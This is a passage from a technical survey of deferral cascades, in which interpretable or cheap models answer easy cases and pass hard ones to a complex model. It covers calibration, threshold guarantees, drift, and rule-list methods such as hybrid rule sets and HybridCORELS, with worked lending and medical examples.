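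With $T = 2$, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, 90% becomes 75% and 80% becomes 67%. All cases stay in the same order, because dividing by a positive number never changes which of two totals is further from zero. A threshold of 0.80 on the old scores therefore defers the same cases as a threshold of 0.67 on the new ones. The deferral curve does not change either, because it records only the error at each deferral rate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) likewise states that, for classifiers with a reject option, no recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can reduce the part of the error that comes from ranking cases wrongly.

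Calibration changes what the threshold means. Suppose a lender's complex model is right 95% of the time on every kind of case, and the lender will defer a case to it only if that adds at least 5 points of accuracy. The lender should then keep cases where the simple model has at least a 90% chance of being right. If the simple model's scores are calibrated, the lender can set the threshold to 0.90. Otherwise, a score of 0.90 could correspond to almost any error rate, and the lender has to find the right threshold by trial on labelled data.

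With three or more classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within each case, but it can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. For example, a case with probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 starts with higher confidence than one with 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. After scaling with $T = 2$, the first case's top probability is 0.47 and the second's is 0.52, because scaling lowers the top probability more when the remaining probability is spread over several classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* describes the gains in ranking from this reordering as real but small.

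Temperature scaling can also make a model overconfident when labelled cases are scarce. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration cases, the best-fitting $T$ is zero, which pushes every confidence to 100%. This could easily happen at a clinic with 40 held-out patients. One fix they suggest is to require $T$ to be at least 1.

### Training the small model to separate right from wrong

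To improve the deferral curve, one has to change the order of the cases. Rabanser and colleagues do this with *Gatekeeper*, a second round of training for a small model that has already learned its task. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}$ sums $-\ln p_y(x)$ over the training cases that the model currently gets right, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability given to the correct class, and divides by the number of cases in the batch. Minimizing this term raises the model's confidence in those cases. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}$ covers the cases that the model currently gets wrong. It sums the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and a flat distribution over all the classes, and also divides by the batch size. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are flat and grows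 as they become more lopsided. With two classes, the divergence for a wrong answer is 0.49 at 95% confidence, 0.02 at 60% and zero at 50%.

The second term flattens the probabilities without using the right answer, so training pushes the model less to get hard cases right, and it gradually stops learning some of them. The setting $\alpha$ controls how strong this effect is. In tests on image classification, low values of $\alpha$ gave the best deferral but consistently made the small model less accurate, while high values improved deferral less but kept or slightly raised the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues saw much the same pattern with Gemma language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters.

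They score deferral as a fraction of the possible improvement over random deferral. A cascade scores 1 if it defers all of the small model's mistakes and nothing else. They report that tuning the small model improved this score by a factor of 0.72 on CIFAR-100, 2 on TinyImageNet (another set of small photographs), 7 on ARC-Easy and 10 on ARC-Challenge. The first figure presumably means a 72% increase, since a ratio of 0.72 would be a decrease. The last two are less impressive than they sound, because the score cannot exceed 1 and so can improve tenfold only if it was at most 0.1 before tuning.

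A better score doesn't always mean a more accurate cascade, because the tuned model is less accurate on its own. Suppose that tuning lowers a small model's accuracy from 70% to 66% but raises its share of the possible gain from 40% to 70% at every deferral rate. With a 90% accurate fallback, the tuned cascade is 4 points worse if it defers nothing, about level at a deferral rate of 20% and 3 points better at 40%. Tuning could therefore be a poor choice for a cascade built for readability, which should defer as little as possible.

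There are other reasons for caution about Gatekeeper. The scoring assumes that the large model never fails where the small one succeeds, which was not true of the mathematics cascade in the previous section. The training is also based only on the small model's mistakes, so the gate can't learn which of them the large model would repeat. The main comparison was with an untuned model, while Jitkrittum and colleagues note that plain confidence thresholds have often done as well as cascades with more complicated training. Gatekeeper also needs a model that learns by small adjustments to its weights, which rules out an ordinary decision tree.

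### Agreement among cheap models

Another way to get a new ranking of cases is to run an ensemble of several simple models and pass a case to the complex model when they disagree. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 method of this kind by Kolawole and colleagues. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on when models should decline to answer, lists ensembles among the few remedies that can change the order of cases.

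Agreement among models is a reliable sign that they are right only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three models for a two-class problem are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 52% of cases and are right on 98.5% of those. If instead all three misclassify the same 10% of cases, and their other errors are independent, each is still right 80% of the time, but they agree on 73% of cases and are right on only 86% of those. Models trained on the same data with the same inputs are probably more like the second group.

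Agreement between models also gives a coarse score. Three models choosing between two classes can only split three to none or two to one, so there is one threshold to choose, whereas a probability offers a range. The cascade has to run all three models on every case. If each needs 5% of the fallback's computation, the three together use 15% before any case is deferred. The extra models reduce readability less if they are short rule lists, though a person then has three lists to check instead of one.

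### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

However good the ranking is, someone still has to choose a threshold, usually using a few hundred or thousand labelled cases. Taking the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate on those cases is the obvious method, but some thresholds will look better than they are by chance, and a search through many tends to find one of these.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the lender wants the simple model to be wrong on at most 5% of the applications it keeps, and accepts a 10% chance of picking a threshold that breaks this limit. The lender sets aside 1,000 labelled applications not used in training. For each threshold, the lender counts the errors among the kept applications and uses the binomial distribution to compute a *p-value*, the chance of seeing that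 few errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly 5%.

| Threshold | Applications kept | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 22 | 3.7% | 0.075 |
| 0.85 | 700 | 31 | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 51 | 6.4% | over 0.9 |

If the lender had planned to test only one threshold, a p-value of 0.10 or less would be enough. With several candidates, the simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 10% equally among them. With four candidates, each p-value has to be at most 0.025, so only the threshold of 0.95 passes. With twenty, the limit falls to 0.005, which allows at most 12 errors in 500, and even the threshold of 0.95 fails because it has more than that.

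The lender can do better by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stopping at the first failure. The lender must choose this order before looking at the results. Each test can then allow the full 10% chance of wrongly approving a threshold, because the lender cannot approve any threshold that is too low without first approving the earliest such threshold, which happens at most 10% of the time. Here 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the lender uses 0.90 and the simple model keeps 60% of applications. The observed error rate at 0.85 was also below 5%, but 700 applications are not enough evidence that the true rate is.

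*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) applies fixed-order binomial tests to a safety-monitoring cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute passes some inputs to an expert model. The tests cover both the error rate and the share of inputs sent to the expert, so the operator also gets a limit on the cost of running the expert.

### A simpler rule for a different target

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that needs no p-values. It works for any bounded loss that can only fall, case by case, as the threshold rises. The share of *all* applications that the simple model keeps and gets wrong is a suitable target, because raising the threshold can only remove applications from that group. With $k$ such errors among $n$ held-out applications, the rule is to take the lowest threshold for which

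$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

For a limit of 4%, the threshold of 0.85 passes, since 32/1,001 is 3.2%, and 0.80 fails at 5.2%. This guarantee is weaker than the one above because it only keeps the error to at most 4% on average over all the held-out samples the lender might have drawn. It doesn't ensure that the error is probably below 4% for the sample the lender did draw.

The hypothesis tests are needed when the target is the error rate among *kept* applications or the error of the whole cascade. The first can rise when the threshold rises, and so can the second, because a deferral can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The 2022 paper shows that the rule can fail as badly as is mathematically possible for such targets.

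A guarantee can limit a stage's errors as a share of the questions it accepts or as a share of all questions, and the two can differ widely. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stage that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its errors are 20% of the questions it accepts but only 2% of all questions. Shares of all questions can be added up across stages, so the paper's method gives each stage its own error budget and tests it on separate data. In a cascade of three language models, this cut the share of accepted wrong answers by 1.3 to 2 percentage points compared with a single budget for the whole system. But the total budget was 45%, which few users would consider safe. The method also doesn't count an error when no stage accepts a question, even if the cascade's final answer is wrong.

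### Guarantees without human labels

Labeling the sample is often the expensive part. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) present BARGAIN, a method that can use the large model itself to label the sample. This works because BARGAIN guarantees only that the cascade will match the large model's output, say, 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover the large model's own mistakes.

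A simple way to get such a guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the observed agreement to exceed the target by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $\delta'$ is the failure chance allowed for one threshold and $n$ is the number of sampled cases above it. With twenty thresholds sharing a 10% failure chance and 500 cases, the margin is 7.3 points. To certify 95% agreement, the lender would have to observe 102.3%, which is impossible. The binomial test can do it with 12 disagreements in 500. Hoeffding's inequality is so wasteful here because it allows for the most variable data possible, while results that are nearly always "agree" vary very little.

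BARGAIN uses a test that accounts for the observed variation. It starts at the highest threshold and samples cases above it until the test passes, then moves down to the next threshold. It stops when a threshold no longer looks worth the extra samples, so it uses few labels on low-confidence cases that would go to the large model anyway. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o calls that each method avoided on four text tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the first model and a target of 90% agreement.

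| Task | Hoeffding | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one threshold per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 0.0 | 41.8 | 36.7 |
| Court opinions | 0.0 | 48.0 | 58.6 |
| Film scripts | 6.8 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia discussions | 0.0 | 48.1 | 42.9 |

Separate thresholds for each predicted class help when the confidence score is more reliable for one answer than for the other, but setting them takes more samples. On three further datasets, BARGAIN avoided at least 97% of calls to the complex model. At most about 2% of the records in those datasets belonged to the class of interest, so answering "no" every time would also have met the target.

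All of these guarantees hold even if the first model is poorly calibrated, as long as the new cases resemble the held-out ones. But bad confidence scores make the cascade rely more on the large model. Zeighami and colleagues point out that when the first model's scores are poor, their guarantee still holds but the cascade is unlikely to be of much use. They tested the effect of poor scores on a related task, which was to find the records of one class with a fixed number of calls to the large model. With enough random noise in the scores, BARGAIN did about as badly as the method based on Hoeffding's inequality.

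### Drift after deployment

The weak point of the proofs is their assumption that the held-out cases and the future ones come from the same population. BARGAIN meets this assumption when it labels a fixed collection of documents, because it draws its sample from that collection. A lender who certifies a threshold on last year's applications and uses it next year can't be sure the assumption holds.

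Suppose a recession doubles the error rate among the applications that the simple model keeps, from the observed 3.7% to 7.3%, well over the 5% limit. The forms look the same as before, so the confidence scores don't change and the simple model still keeps 60% of all applications at the threshold of 0.90. The deferral rate would therefore not change at all, whereas in the damaged-image experiment described earlier it at least changed, though in the wrong direction.

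A smaller change can also weaken the guarantee. If 5% of next year's applications are of a kind that the held-out sample did not contain, the simple model might keep all of them and get all of them wrong. The guaranteed error limit of 4% over all applications could then become about 9%. The 2022 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a similar formal bound, which loosens as the new cases become statistically more distant from the held-out ones.

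The lender can correct for some kinds of drift. If it starts to get more young applicants, but young applicants repay at the same rate as before, it can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the young people in the held-out sample. It can estimate the weights from new applications without waiting to see who repays. Reweighting doesn't work for the recession, because the same kind of applicant now repays less often.

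To detect that, the lender needs true outcomes for a random sample of the cases the simple model kept. Comparing its answers with the fallback's is quicker, but a fallback trained on the same old loans will probably make the same mistakes. The sample also has to be fairly large. Suppose the lender checks 100 kept applications and raises an alarm if it finds ten or more errors. A model with an error rate exactly at the 5% limit would set off a false alarm about 3% of the time, but the model in the recession, with an error rate of 7.3%, would set off the alarm only about 20% of the time.

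## Rule lists and linear models that answer the easy cases

A set of rules is both the simple model and the gate, because cases that match no rule go to the complex model. This makes the cascade easy to run but harder to train, since training has to determine both which cases the rules should answer and what the answers should be. Most methods for training these cascades date from 2018 to 2024, and their inventors usually call the results "hybrid" models.

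### What makes a rule worth adding

Several of these methods minimise some version of the same quantity, which Ferry and colleagues write as

$$\frac{\text{errors of the whole cascade}}{N} + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of rules}) + \beta \cdot \frac{\text{deferred cases}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training cases, $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule and $\beta$ is the penalty for deferral. Without the middle term, this is the same risk that gave the best possible gate earlier, with $\beta$ in place of $c$. The middle term keeps the rules few enough to read and limits overfitting.

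Suppose a new rule would take over a share $s$ of all cases from the black box, and its error rate on those cases is higher by $e$. Adding it increases the total by $se + \lambda$ and reduces the deferral penalty by $\beta s$, so it is worth adding when

$$s(\beta - e) > \lambda.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, a rule as accurate as the black box is worth adding only if it covers more than 10% of cases. A rule 2 percentage points less accurate has to cover about 17%, and one 5 points less accurate is never worth adding.

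Finding the best combination of rules is hard, even though judging a single rule is easy. 300 candidate rules can form about 8 billion ordered lists of four, and the value of each rule depends on which cases the others already cover.

### Hybrid rule sets

The heart disease cascade described at the start is an example of Wang's method, *hybrid rule sets*. The method uses one set of rules for the positive class and another for the negative class, and a case that matches both counts as positive. Training the rules requires the black box's predictions on the training cases, but no knowledge of how the black box works. A hospital could therefore put rules in front of a model whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

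Training begins with a standard data-mining program that lists combinations of conditions that occur often in the data. Wang discards rules that cover very few cases, because they can't prevent enough errors to offset the penalty for an extra rule. With a penalty of 0.001 and 10,000 training cases, a rule has to cover roughly ten cases.

The search then starts with no rules, so the black box answers everything, and makes one small change at a time. About a third of the changes remove a rule and another third add one. For the rest, the program picks a case that the cascade gets wrong and tries to fix it. If the black box made the error, the program adds a rule that covers the case and gives the right label. The search keeps every change that improves the objective. It also keeps some changes that worsen the objective, though fewer as time goes on, which helps it move past the first decent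 set of rules it finds.

Wang looked for "free" transparency, the largest share of cases that the rules could answer without making the cascade less accurate than the black box alone. The table gives this share for three kinds of black box that each combine many simple trees.

| Task | Random forest | AdaBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile delinquency | 82% | 61% | 78% |
| Credit card default | 91% | 89% | 90% |
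| Repeat offending | 82% | 79% | 65% |
| Hospital readmission (diabetes) | 10% | 26% | 20% |

None of these cascades used more than five rules. In a fifth test, on Yelp reviews, lists of words such as "delicious" and "horrible" classified 43% of the reviews with no loss of accuracy compared with a neural network. Wang seems to have picked the most transparent cascades based on their results on the test data, so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

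A two-stage classifier can also have high transparency even if its simple model predicts only one outcome. The 78% for juvenile delinquency comes from a single rule, which predicts no delinquency for children who report no weapon attack by family or friends and no friends who threaten people or break into places. The black box therefore makes every prediction of delinquency.

In an application to medical crowdfunding, greater transparency came with lower accuracy. The task was to predict which campaigns would raise less than 10% of their target. A neural network that used daily data from a campaign's first week was 96% accurate. Wang restricted the rules to information available at launch, and a cascade in which seven rules answered 82% of cases was 77% accurate.

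Some of those rules are easy to read but unconvincing. One predicts failure for any campaign launched before the 18th of the month. Another predicts failure for some of the campaigns launched before the 6th, which the first rule already covers, so deleting it would improve the objective. Either the published table has a misprint or the random search stopped before finding the best set of rules.

### Linear models with two cut-offs

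In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Qihang Lin applied the idea to the weighted total, or score, that a linear model computes. A score at or above an upper cut-off, $\theta_+$, gives a positive prediction, and a score at or below a lower cut-off, $\theta_-$, gives a negative one. The black box handles the cases with scores in between. If a lender's cut-offs were 2 and 5, an applicant who scored 6 would get the loan, one who scored 1 would not, and the black box would classify one who scored 3.

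Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha_1\, r(\mathbf{w}) + \alpha_2\,(\theta_+ - \theta_-).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the cascade fits the training data. The second term discourages complicated weights $\mathbf{w}$, and the third narrows the gap between the cut-offs so the linear model answers more cases.

Wang and Lin's measure of fit, $\mathcal{L}$, compares each training case's score with only one cut-off. If the black box would approve an applicant, $\mathcal{L}$ uses the lower cut-off, because the cascade can refuse the applicant only if the score is at or below it. If the black box would refuse, $\mathcal{L}$ uses the upper cut-off. The resulting objective is convex, so any local minimum is also the overall minimum. Standard methods can therefore find the best weights and cut-offs together, whereas a random search through sets of rules can miss the best set.

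The gap between the cut-offs is only a rough measure of the deferral rate, because a narrow gap where many applicants have similar scores can contain more of them than a wide gap elsewhere. In 2020 Rafique, Wang and colleagues published a further version with "linear competitors", in which several linear models score each case and the black box classifies it when no score is clearly the highest.

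### Letting the user choose where the rules stop

With hybrid rule sets, the designer fixes which cases get a readable answer. In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) let the user choose. Their *companion rule list* is an ordered list of rules, and the user can switch to the black box at any level. Someone who wants the highest accuracy might use only the first rule and send everything else to the black box, while someone who values readable answers more can go further down the list.

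The table shows a rule list they trained on the juvenile delinquency survey. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the total accuracy lost if the black box takes over after the rule in that row.

| Rule | Prediction | Cases covered | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy on the same cases | Accuracy lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No delinquency | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0 |
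| 2 | Delinquency | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | No delinquency | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.6 points |
| 4 | Delinquency | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 1.1 points |

The first rule loses no accuracy, but the fourth is barely better than chance. The second covers boys who have ever tried a cigarette. As printed, the first rule applies only to children who have been attacked with a weapon, which is very unlikely to be true of 84% of them. Wang's rule for the same survey has the opposite condition, so this is presumably a misprint. A similar mistake would be very hard to spot in the description of a random forest.

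Because the designer doesn't know where each user will stop, the training program maximises the area under a curve of accuracy against transparency, minus a penalty for each rule. If $T_m$ is the share of cases that the first $m$ rules cover and $A_m$ is the accuracy of the cascade that uses those rules, the area is

$$\frac12 \sum_m (A_m + A_{m-1})(T_m - T_{m-1}).$$

Fitting the rules around the black box helped only a little. Pan and colleagues compared their lists with two kinds of rule list trained without the black box. On eight datasets, with a random forest as the black box, the area for their lists was at most 1.1 points larger than for the better alternative, and on one dataset it was 0.2 points smaller.

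They also asked 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business, to choose between a rule and a black box after seeing the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% accepted the rule when its accuracy was up to 4% lower than the black box's in relative terms. The share fell by about 20 points at a 5% gap, but at least 30% still preferred the rule at a 25% gap. Their answers had no consequences for them, so it is hard to know what a patient or a loan applicant would choose.

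### Sufficient explanations and a guarantee

An applicant who is refused a loan "because your credit utilization is above 20%" might reasonably conclude that the lender refuses everyone above 20%. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation *sufficient* if everyone who meets its stated condition gets the same decision. Explanations that only approximate a black box often fail this test. For example, one applicant might be told they were refused because their salary is 15,000, while another with a salary of 10,000 gets a loan.

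A single rule from a list isn't always sufficient either. Suppose the first rule approves anyone with large savings and the second refuses anyone with utilization above 20%. Someone with high utilization but large savings gets the loan, so a sufficient explanation of a refusal has to mention the lack of large savings too. In general, it has to include every condition the program checked. If all the rules lead to refusal, though, each rule is sufficient by itself. This would suit a lender that only has to explain refusals.

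Frost and colleagues say that most earlier methods, including hybrid rule sets and HybridCORELS (Ferry and colleagues' method, described below), lack sufficiency, because a separate gate might send one person to the rules and a similar person to the black box. This is too harsh on both methods, because their rules are the gate, so anyone who matches a rule gets an answer from the rules. Listing the earlier conditions makes the explanation sufficient, as it does in Frost and colleagues' own lists. The criticism does apply to companion rule lists if users can switch between the rule and the black box case by case, because two people who match the same rule could then get different answers.

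Their other contribution is a guarantee about the quality of the list. The algorithm that provides it is simple:

1. Consider only rules that cover at least a set share of the training cases, not counting cases that earlier rules have taken.
2. Of these, add the rule with the lowest error rate on those remaining cases.
3. Repeat until the list covers enough cases, then send the rest to the black box.

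Suppose some list of $k$ rules covers a share $c$ of the training cases and is wrong on a share $b$ of those it covers. For any $0 < \alpha < \beta < 1$ (not the penalties from before), the algorithm, with suitable settings, produces a list with at most $k/\alpha$ rules, coverage of at least $(1-\beta)c$ and an error rate of at most $b/(\beta-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1/4$ and $\beta = 1/2$, the algorithm's list has at most four times as many rules as the original list, at least half its coverage and at most four times its error rate.

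The proof compares the algorithm's choices with the unknown best list. Until the algorithm reaches its coverage target, at least a share $\beta$ of the cases that the best list covers are still available. Rules from the best list that have become too small to consider account for at most a share $\alpha$ of the list's cases, so the remaining rules cover at least a share $\beta - \alpha$. Even if all of the best list's errors fell on those cases, the average error rate of these rules would be at most $b/(\beta-\alpha)$. At least one of them is as good as that average, so the algorithm, which picks the best available rule, does at least as well.

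This guarantee is weak in practice. If the best list had five rules, covered 60% of cases and was wrong on 3% of them, the guarantee would still hold for a list of twenty rules that covered 30% and was wrong on 12% of them. The algorithm also has to consider combinations of up to $k$ basic rules, and there are about 20 billion ways to choose five rules from 300. The experiments used at most three conditions per rule, so the theorem applies to them only in comparison with very short lists.

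The results were much better than the guarantee. On 13 datasets, the rules covered 69% of test cases on average, and the cascade was less than half a point less accurate than the best black box. The small loss is partly by design, because Frost and colleagues kept adding rules only while the error on held-out data stayed within half a point of the black box's. Coverage varied widely:

| Dataset | Cases covered by rules | Rules | Accuracy of cascade | Accuracy of black box |
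|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 12.4% | 1 | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| Mushrooms | 26.5% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Adult Income | 89.6% | 21 | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 98.4% | 28 | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| COMPAS | 99.9% | 15 | 66.6% | 66.8% |

On the last two datasets, the lender or court could drop the black box. But a list of 28 rules is a lot for people to follow, especially if a full explanation has to include all the rules that didn't match.

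### Same settings, different transparency

An organisation that has promised readable answers for at least half of its cases needs a method that reliably provides them. Ferry and colleagues reran the two older rule-based methods with different random seeds, which determine the random choices in a search. For hybrid rule sets, runs with the same deferral penalty varied so much that raising the penalty did not reliably raise transparency. On Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, transparency jumped from 0 to about 0.5 at a penalty of around 0.01.

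Companion rule lists had a similar problem, even though each run provides several levels of transparency. On COMPAS, in half of the runs, a user who wanted at least 50% transparency had to accept about 75%, because those lists had no level in between.

Better searching alone wouldn't solve this, because a penalty can skip a level of transparency even when the program finds the best rules. Suppose that three cascades are available:

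| Transparency | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% |
| 30% | 16.5% |
| 60% | 17.0% |

The first cascade has the lowest total when the deferral penalty $\beta$ is below 0.033, and the third has the lowest total when $\beta$ is above it. No value of $\beta$ selects the middle cascade, even though it might be what a user with a 30% target needs.

### HybridCORELS and a hard minimum

Ferry and colleagues' own method, HybridCORELS, lets the user set a minimum transparency directly. It is based on CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list by *branch and bound*. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any longer version of each list could achieve. If that total is worse than the best one found so far, CORELS discards the list and all longer versions of it.

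The lowest possible total is

$$\frac{\text{errors by the rules so far} + \text{unavoidable errors on the rest}}{N} + \lambda\,(\text{number of rules so far} + 1).$$

Unavoidable errors arise when cases have identical inputs but different labels, since no model can get all of them right. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and a list of two rules is already wrong on 24% of all cases, with unavoidable errors on another 2%. Any extension has at least three rules, so its total is at least 0.24 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.29. If the program has already found a list with a total of 0.27, it can ignore every list that starts with those two rules.

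HybridCORELS enforces a minimum transparency, such as 70%, by accepting a list as the new best only if it covers at least that share of the training cases. It still explores lists that cover less, because adding rules could bring them up to the minimum. The deferral penalty remains but is so small that it only breaks ties. In Ferry and colleagues' tests, transparency on new cases was very close to transparency on the training data.

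*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of such search methods, notes that HybridCORELS offers both control over transparency and a certificate that the readable part is optimal. The certificate means only that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a better total on the training data. Ferry and colleagues allowed each search an hour of computing time, and a search that runs out of time returns its best list without a certificate.

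### Which model to train first

All the earlier methods train the black box first and then fit the rules around it, and HybridCORELS can do the same. Because the black box's predictions are already known, the program can count the whole cascade's errors exactly and place rules where they correct the black box's mistakes. This order also suits an organisation that already has a good black box.

The alternative, which Ferry and colleagues introduced, is to train the rules first and then a black box for the cases they leave. A black box trained only on those cases could overfit, especially if the rules have taken most of the data. So Ferry and colleagues train it on all the cases but give the deferred ones more weight:

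$$w_i = \frac{e^{\alpha d_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha d_j}},$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the rules defer case $i$ and 0 if they answer it. With $\alpha = 0$, all cases count equally. With $\alpha = 1$, an error on a deferred case counts 2.7 times as much as an error on another case, and with $\alpha = 2$, 7.4 times as much.

When AdaBoost was the black box, setting $\alpha$ to 2 made it more accurate on deferred test cases in 93% of the experiments. The largest gain at any setting was 2.3 points, but that cascade deferred only 5% of cases, so its overall accuracy rose by about 0.1 points. Very high values of $\alpha$ sometimes caused overfitting.

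When the rules are trained before the black box, their training has to account for the cases they defer. HybridCORELS does this by adding the unavoidable errors among deferred cases to the rules' own errors, which assumes that the black box will get every other deferred case right. Ferry and colleagues also tried a version that only maximized the rules' own accuracy. On employment data with transparency of about 80%, that version left the black box with many cases that had identical inputs but conflicting labels. The black box was 60.4% accurate on the cases it received, compared with 71.9% in the standard version, and the whole cascade was 2 percentage points less accurate.

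### Results on census and court records

Ferry and colleagues tested the methods on Adult Income (48,842 people from the 1994 US census), ACS Employment (203,358 people in Texas in 2018) and COMPAS (6,150 offenders in Broward County, Florida). They used three kinds of black box and five random splits of each dataset. Their figures are more trustworthy than those for free transparency above because they chose the settings on one part of the data and measured results on another.

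This is one of the lists that HybridCORELS learned for predicting whether someone has a job, with the black box trained first:

- If the person is in the oldest age group and female, predict not employed.
- Otherwise, if the person is the husband or wife of the householder and has no disability, predict employed.
- Otherwise, if the person is in the oldest age group and native-born, predict not employed.
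- Otherwise, if the person is the household's reference person and has no disability, predict employed.
- Otherwise, use AdaBoost.

The order of the rules matters. An older, native-born widower who is the reference person and has no disability matches both the third and fourth rules. The third rule comes first, so the prediction is "not employed".

The four rules answer 73.0% of test cases, and the cascade is 73.7% accurate. A companion rule list for the same data had five rules and the same accuracy, with slightly higher transparency (75.8%). Searching for the optimal list therefore made little difference in this example, and the main advantage of HybridCORELS was control over transparency. Across all the experiments, its two versions matched or outperformed the older methods, except on ACS Employment, where the rules-first version did worse when transparency was above about 85%.

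On Adult Income and ACS Employment, HybridCORELS reached about 70% transparency without losing accuracy relative to the black box alone, and this held for all three black boxes. But Heile and colleagues found in 2026 that none of three methods (hybrid rule sets, HybridCORELS, and Frost and colleagues' method) could stay within 2 points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets without deferring most cases.

On COMPAS, the cascade was more accurate than the black box alone. HybridCORELS learned three rules for predicting whether someone would reoffend within two years:

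- If the person has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is between 24 and 30, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no.

The rules answered 42.7% of test cases, and a random forest handled the rest. The cascade was 68.1% accurate, better than the forest alone. A test set of about 1,230 people is too small to show much about a single cascade, but the improvement was consistent when the rules came first. The likely reason is that a forest can fit accidental patterns in noisy data, which simple rules avoid on the cases they answer. However, Frost and colleagues' rules covered practically everyone in the COMPAS data with almost no loss of accuracy, so a court might be able to use rules alone instead of a cascade.

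### The theory of a "sweet spot"

Ferry and colleagues also have a theoretical argument that a medium level of transparency can give the best accuracy. Let $\tau$ be the transparency, $M$ the number of training cases, and $|H_c|$ and $|H_s|$ the numbers of possible complex and simple models. Assume that the best division of cases between the two models is known and that some cascade makes no errors at all. The chance that training produces a cascade with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ is then at most about

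$$|H_c|\,\big(\tau + (1-\tau)e^{-\varepsilon}\big)^M + |H_s|\,\big((1-\tau) + \tau e^{-\varepsilon}\big)^M.$$

(The full formula has two more terms, which matter only when $\tau$ is very close to 0 or 1.)

The first term bounds the chance that a bad complex model fits its share of the training cases perfectly by luck. It grows as transparency rises, because the complex model then has fewer cases to learn from. The second term does the same for the simple model and shrinks as transparency rises. The sum is smallest at an intermediate transparency, which Ferry and colleagues call the sweet spot. A more complex black box needs more data, so it moves the sweet spot towards lower transparency. A larger dataset moves it towards higher transparency.

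They describe the bound as loose and warn that its sweet spot does not indicate the best transparency for a real system, which has to be found by experiment. The bound is loose partly because it adds up the chances of failure for every possible model as if no two could fail together. There are more than $10^{2600}$ possible decision trees of depth 10 on 200 yes-or-no inputs. If the black box were just one such tree and the rules answered half of the cases, the bound on the chance of an error rate above 10% would stay above 1, and so be meaningless, until there were about 125,000 training cases. A random forest contains many trees, and the COMPAS dataset has only 6,150 people. The bound also assumes that some cascade makes no errors, but on COMPAS even the cascade that beat the forest was wrong about almost a third of the people in the test.

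## Decision trees that defer, and when a tree alone is enough

Unlike a rule list, which checks its conditions in one fixed order, a decision tree can check different conditions depending on the earlier results. In a cascade, some of the tree's leaves hold "defer" instead of a class.

### What a leaf should hold

Suppose 200 past borrowers land in one leaf, of whom 140 repaid and 60 defaulted. If the leaf predicts "will repay", it makes 60 errors. Suppose also that the fallback gets 36 of these borrowers wrong and the lender counts each deferral as 0.05 of an error. Deferring then costs 36 + 0.05 × 200 = 46, which is less than 60, so the leaf should defer. The general rule is to defer when

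$$\text{fallback's errors} + \eta \times \text{cases in the leaf} < \text{errors of the majority label},$$

where $\eta$ is the penalty for each deferral. This is the optimal gate from earlier, applied to a group of cases at once. The fallback is 12 points more accurate on this group, so the leaf should defer for any penalty below 0.12.

Another question might do better than either option. Say that asking about missed payments splits the 200 borrowers as follows:

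| Group | Borrowers | Errors of majority label | Fallback's errors | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 120 | 15 | 14 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 80 | 35 | 22 | 26 |

The tree should answer for the first group and send the second to the black box, which lowers the total from 46 to 41. The question is therefore worth adding if the penalty for an extra leaf is below 5. It sends 120 fewer borrowers to the black box but adds one error.

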